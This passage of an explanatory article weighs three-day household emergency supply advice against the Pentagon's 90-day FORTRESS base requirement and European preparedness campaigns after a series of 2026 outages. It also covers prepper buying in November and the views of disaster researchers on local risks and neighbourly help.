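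People still had running water and working kitchens during both attacks, but they lacked gasoline after the first and had trouble getting prescriptions after the second. Three days of water would have been useless, but Luckey's less quoted advice about refilling medicine would have helped some patients for the first few days. In FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Doomsday' preppers stock up on emergency supplies*, cyber intelligence specialist Arif Halaby recommends keeping the car's tank at least half full, which suits the Colonial case better.

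Stored water would matter more if hackers shut down a power or water company. In the best-known blackout caused by hackers, about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine lost power for several hours in December 2015. Workers restored it by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. A more destructive attack could cut power for longer, especially if it damaged equipment that takes months to replace, but no hacker is publicly known to have caused a large blackout in the United States.

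Texas is the closest match for Luckey's advice. The power was out for about three days, and millions of people couldn't safely drink their tap water. But cold was the leading cause of death, so blankets and warm clothes were at least as important as food. Luckey didn't mention them, but *Build A Kit* does.

A three-day supply can still be useful in a disaster that lasts for weeks. On Guam it would have run out long before the power came back, but a household needs only enough to last until someone can deliver more. This makes the agencies' reason for three days better than Luckey's.

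### Ninety days for military bases

The Pentagon is planning for much longer disruptions. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced FORTRESS America, a program to make major military bases less dependent on civilian services. He said bases would generate their own power so they "stay lit" if an adversary takes down the grid (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon memo outlines plan to operationalize new ‘FORTRESS America’ program office*).

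The 90-day figure came out later, on 25 October, when Fox News Digital reported on internal Pentagon documents. They describe a requirement for major bases in the continental United States to run for at least 90 days without outside power, water, fuel or communications. Some headlines called this an order, but *The Pentagon and Britain are bracing for the power to go out* (Lake, 2026) describes it as "a requirement now in development". The Pentagon has not published a directive containing the number, and nobody has shown that any base meets the requirement, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's an Intolerable Risk'*.

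The program's main concern is war. *What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026) cites the attacks on power stations in Ukraine and quotes Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, predicting that "global supply chains will break" in the next major conflict. Cyberattacks are also part of the reasoning. Lake notes that American agencies warned in 2024 that Chinese state-backed hackers had broken into energy, water and communications networks, possibly to disrupt them in a future conflict. The 2024 warning is stronger evidence for the strategic half of Luckey's claim than this year's warnings about attackers' targets, because it describes access the hackers had already gained.

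Making the bases independent will take years. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Prepares for Potential War* (2026) reports that officials are still working out the energy needs of about 500 installations and have set no completion date. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the program could cost "scores of billions of dollars, if not hundreds of billions". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called some of the goals "extremely ambitious". Under a separate project, the Army hopes to have its first small nuclear reactor running on a base by the end of September 2028.

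None of this means that families need 90 days of supplies, because a household only has to wait for help, while a base has to keep aircraft flying during a crisis. For four people, 90 days would require 360 gallons of water, weighing about a ton and a half. RadarOnline's *Ex-FBI Deputy Director Issues Chilling Warning to Americans* (2026) reports that Dan Bongino, a former deputy director of the FBI, urged his podcast audience in October to fortify their homes ("Fortress my house"), but the minimum he recommended was three days of supplies.

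### Britain, Sweden and the European Union

Britain launched a campaign called Be Ready on 22 October 2026, asking households to prepare for three days without essential services. The launch came the day after the PHP2Shell patch, and the government had taken some of its own websites offline as a precaution, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026).

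Keir Starmer had planned the campaign for months earlier, but Andy Burnham, who succeeded him as prime minister, delayed it because he worried about starting his term on a gloomy note. The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026) reports that ministers then published it with little fanfare to avoid panic buying. Security Minister Dan Jarvis cited the previous winter's storms and that summer's wildfires as reasons for the advice, and the campaign's website also mentions cyberattacks.

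Jarvis said the advice brought Britain into line with its neighbors. The European Commission recommended in March 2025 that households be able to manage for at least 72 hours, and France, Ireland and the Netherlands give similar advice. Sweden asks for a week, in guidance for "crisis or war" that cites nearby fighting, extreme weather, terrorism and cyberattacks. A longer period makes sense for a country preparing for war, because soldiers and emergency crews would be busy elsewhere. Japan, which mainly fears natural disasters, was due on 2 November to start urging households to store at least three days of food, water and toilet supplies.

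Few people feel they meet even the shorter standard. In British government research, only 13% of people felt prepared for an emergency that cut off essential services, and 84% wanted more information, according to NDTV Profit's *UK Preparing For Emergency?*. According to the 2016 American page, about half of US adults lacked the necessary resources and plans. These figures can't show which country is better prepared, because they are a decade apart and the British figure records how people feel, while the American one concerns what they have. Ron Hubbard, who sells underground bunkers, gives a much higher estimate of American preparedness, at 80 million self-described preppers.

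### What people bought in November

Many Americans ignored Vance and Mullin. Mukunda (2026) wrote in *Americans are better preppers than their government* that Walmart and Costco were reporting higher sales of everything from propane tanks to canned food. He gave no figures, but his account is the best evidence of a national rise in buying. Jeff Edelstein, who runs a survival store in Los Angeles, told FOX 11 that customers were panicking and would "listen to anything people are saying online".

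There is less evidence for the stories of empty shelves and doubled prices. KJZZ's *Being a prepper once came with a stigma*, an NPR article, describes a video filmed at a Utah Costco by Krystal Christensen, who makes videos about preparedness. The store had only a few boxes left of some goods, including generators. The article appeared about a week after the ground stop and said she had posted the video 13 days earlier, so she filmed it before the outages began. The shoppers may have been reacting to the news about FORTRESS and the European campaigns, which NPR also mentions as a cause of concern.

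The claim about prices comes from Derrick James, who makes preparedness videos in Maine. *Preppers aren't afraid of an outage* (Diaz) quotes him as saying that he looked up military ready-to-eat meals on Amazon and found that sellers had "just, like, doubled their prices". This is one person's observation about one specialist product. James also said that an emergency radio sold out two days after he mentioned it in a video, though the video itself may have created some of the demand. He said interest in preparedness rose similarly after Hurricane Katrina and during the Covid-19 pandemic.

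Tricia Wachtendorf, who helps run the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, called "widespread panic" a myth. In her experience, the harder problem is getting people to take any protective action, because preparing takes time. She thought it was good if the outages got people talking about preparing.

Shelves can empty without much panic, though. If every household bought three days of food on top of its usual seven in the same week, sales would rise by 43%, which many stores couldn't handle. Spread over ten weeks, the same purchases would raise sales by only about 4%. Bottled water is more vulnerable because most people usually drink from the tap. If the average person buys a gallon a week, an extra three gallons each would quadruple demand. In October, Jim Bligh of the British Retail Consortium, which represents shops, told members of Parliament he didn't know whether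 stores would run out if the government told people to buy a set amount of water.

The British government asks people to check their cupboards first, then add missing items gradually during ordinary shopping trips. FLASH gives similar advice to spread the cost. Luckey did not include this advice when he made his suggestion to a nervous public during a series of outages.

### Different homes, different risks

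Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA under President Biden, objects to giving everyone the same list because "not everybody needs the same things," as she told NPR. She would start with local dangers, such as tornadoes, hurricanes or blizzards, and she thinks some people don't need weeks of food because they are unlikely to be cut off for long.

Which supplies are useful depends partly on where someone lives. Monique Imroth's main risk in San Diego County is wildfire, and she has had to leave home quickly during recent fires. A hundred pounds of water in the garage is little use to someone who has minutes to get out. She needs medicine, documents and clothes in a bag by the door. But she also keeps a well-stocked pantry, which she says can feed a family during a job loss.

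Criswell's objection applies more to the larger stockpiles people were building in November than to three days of supplies. Teri Brown and her husband, who live near Denver, bought two 55-gallon water tanks, enough to last them 55 days at a gallon each per day. Three days of supplies are cheap enough to be reasonable for nearly anyone with room to store them, whatever the local danger.

Three days of supplies aren't cheap for everyone, however. James Kendra, who directs the Delaware center with Wachtendorf, considers knowing one's neighbors a form of preparedness too, and it costs nothing. He said practically every study of disasters has found that groups of people who help one another are important. Bongino, by contrast, had told listeners to stock up because their neighbors would have no extra food. The researchers' view has better evidence, and the two kinds of preparation work well together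 because a household with supplies can share them.

Wachtendorf suggests asking relatives now what they would do, including children away at college and parents in care homes. Kendra adds that people should know where to shut off their gas and water and how to use a generator safely. Generator safety is urgent for anyone who bought their first generator in November, because the exhaust contains carbon monoxide and can kill people if the generator is run indoors.
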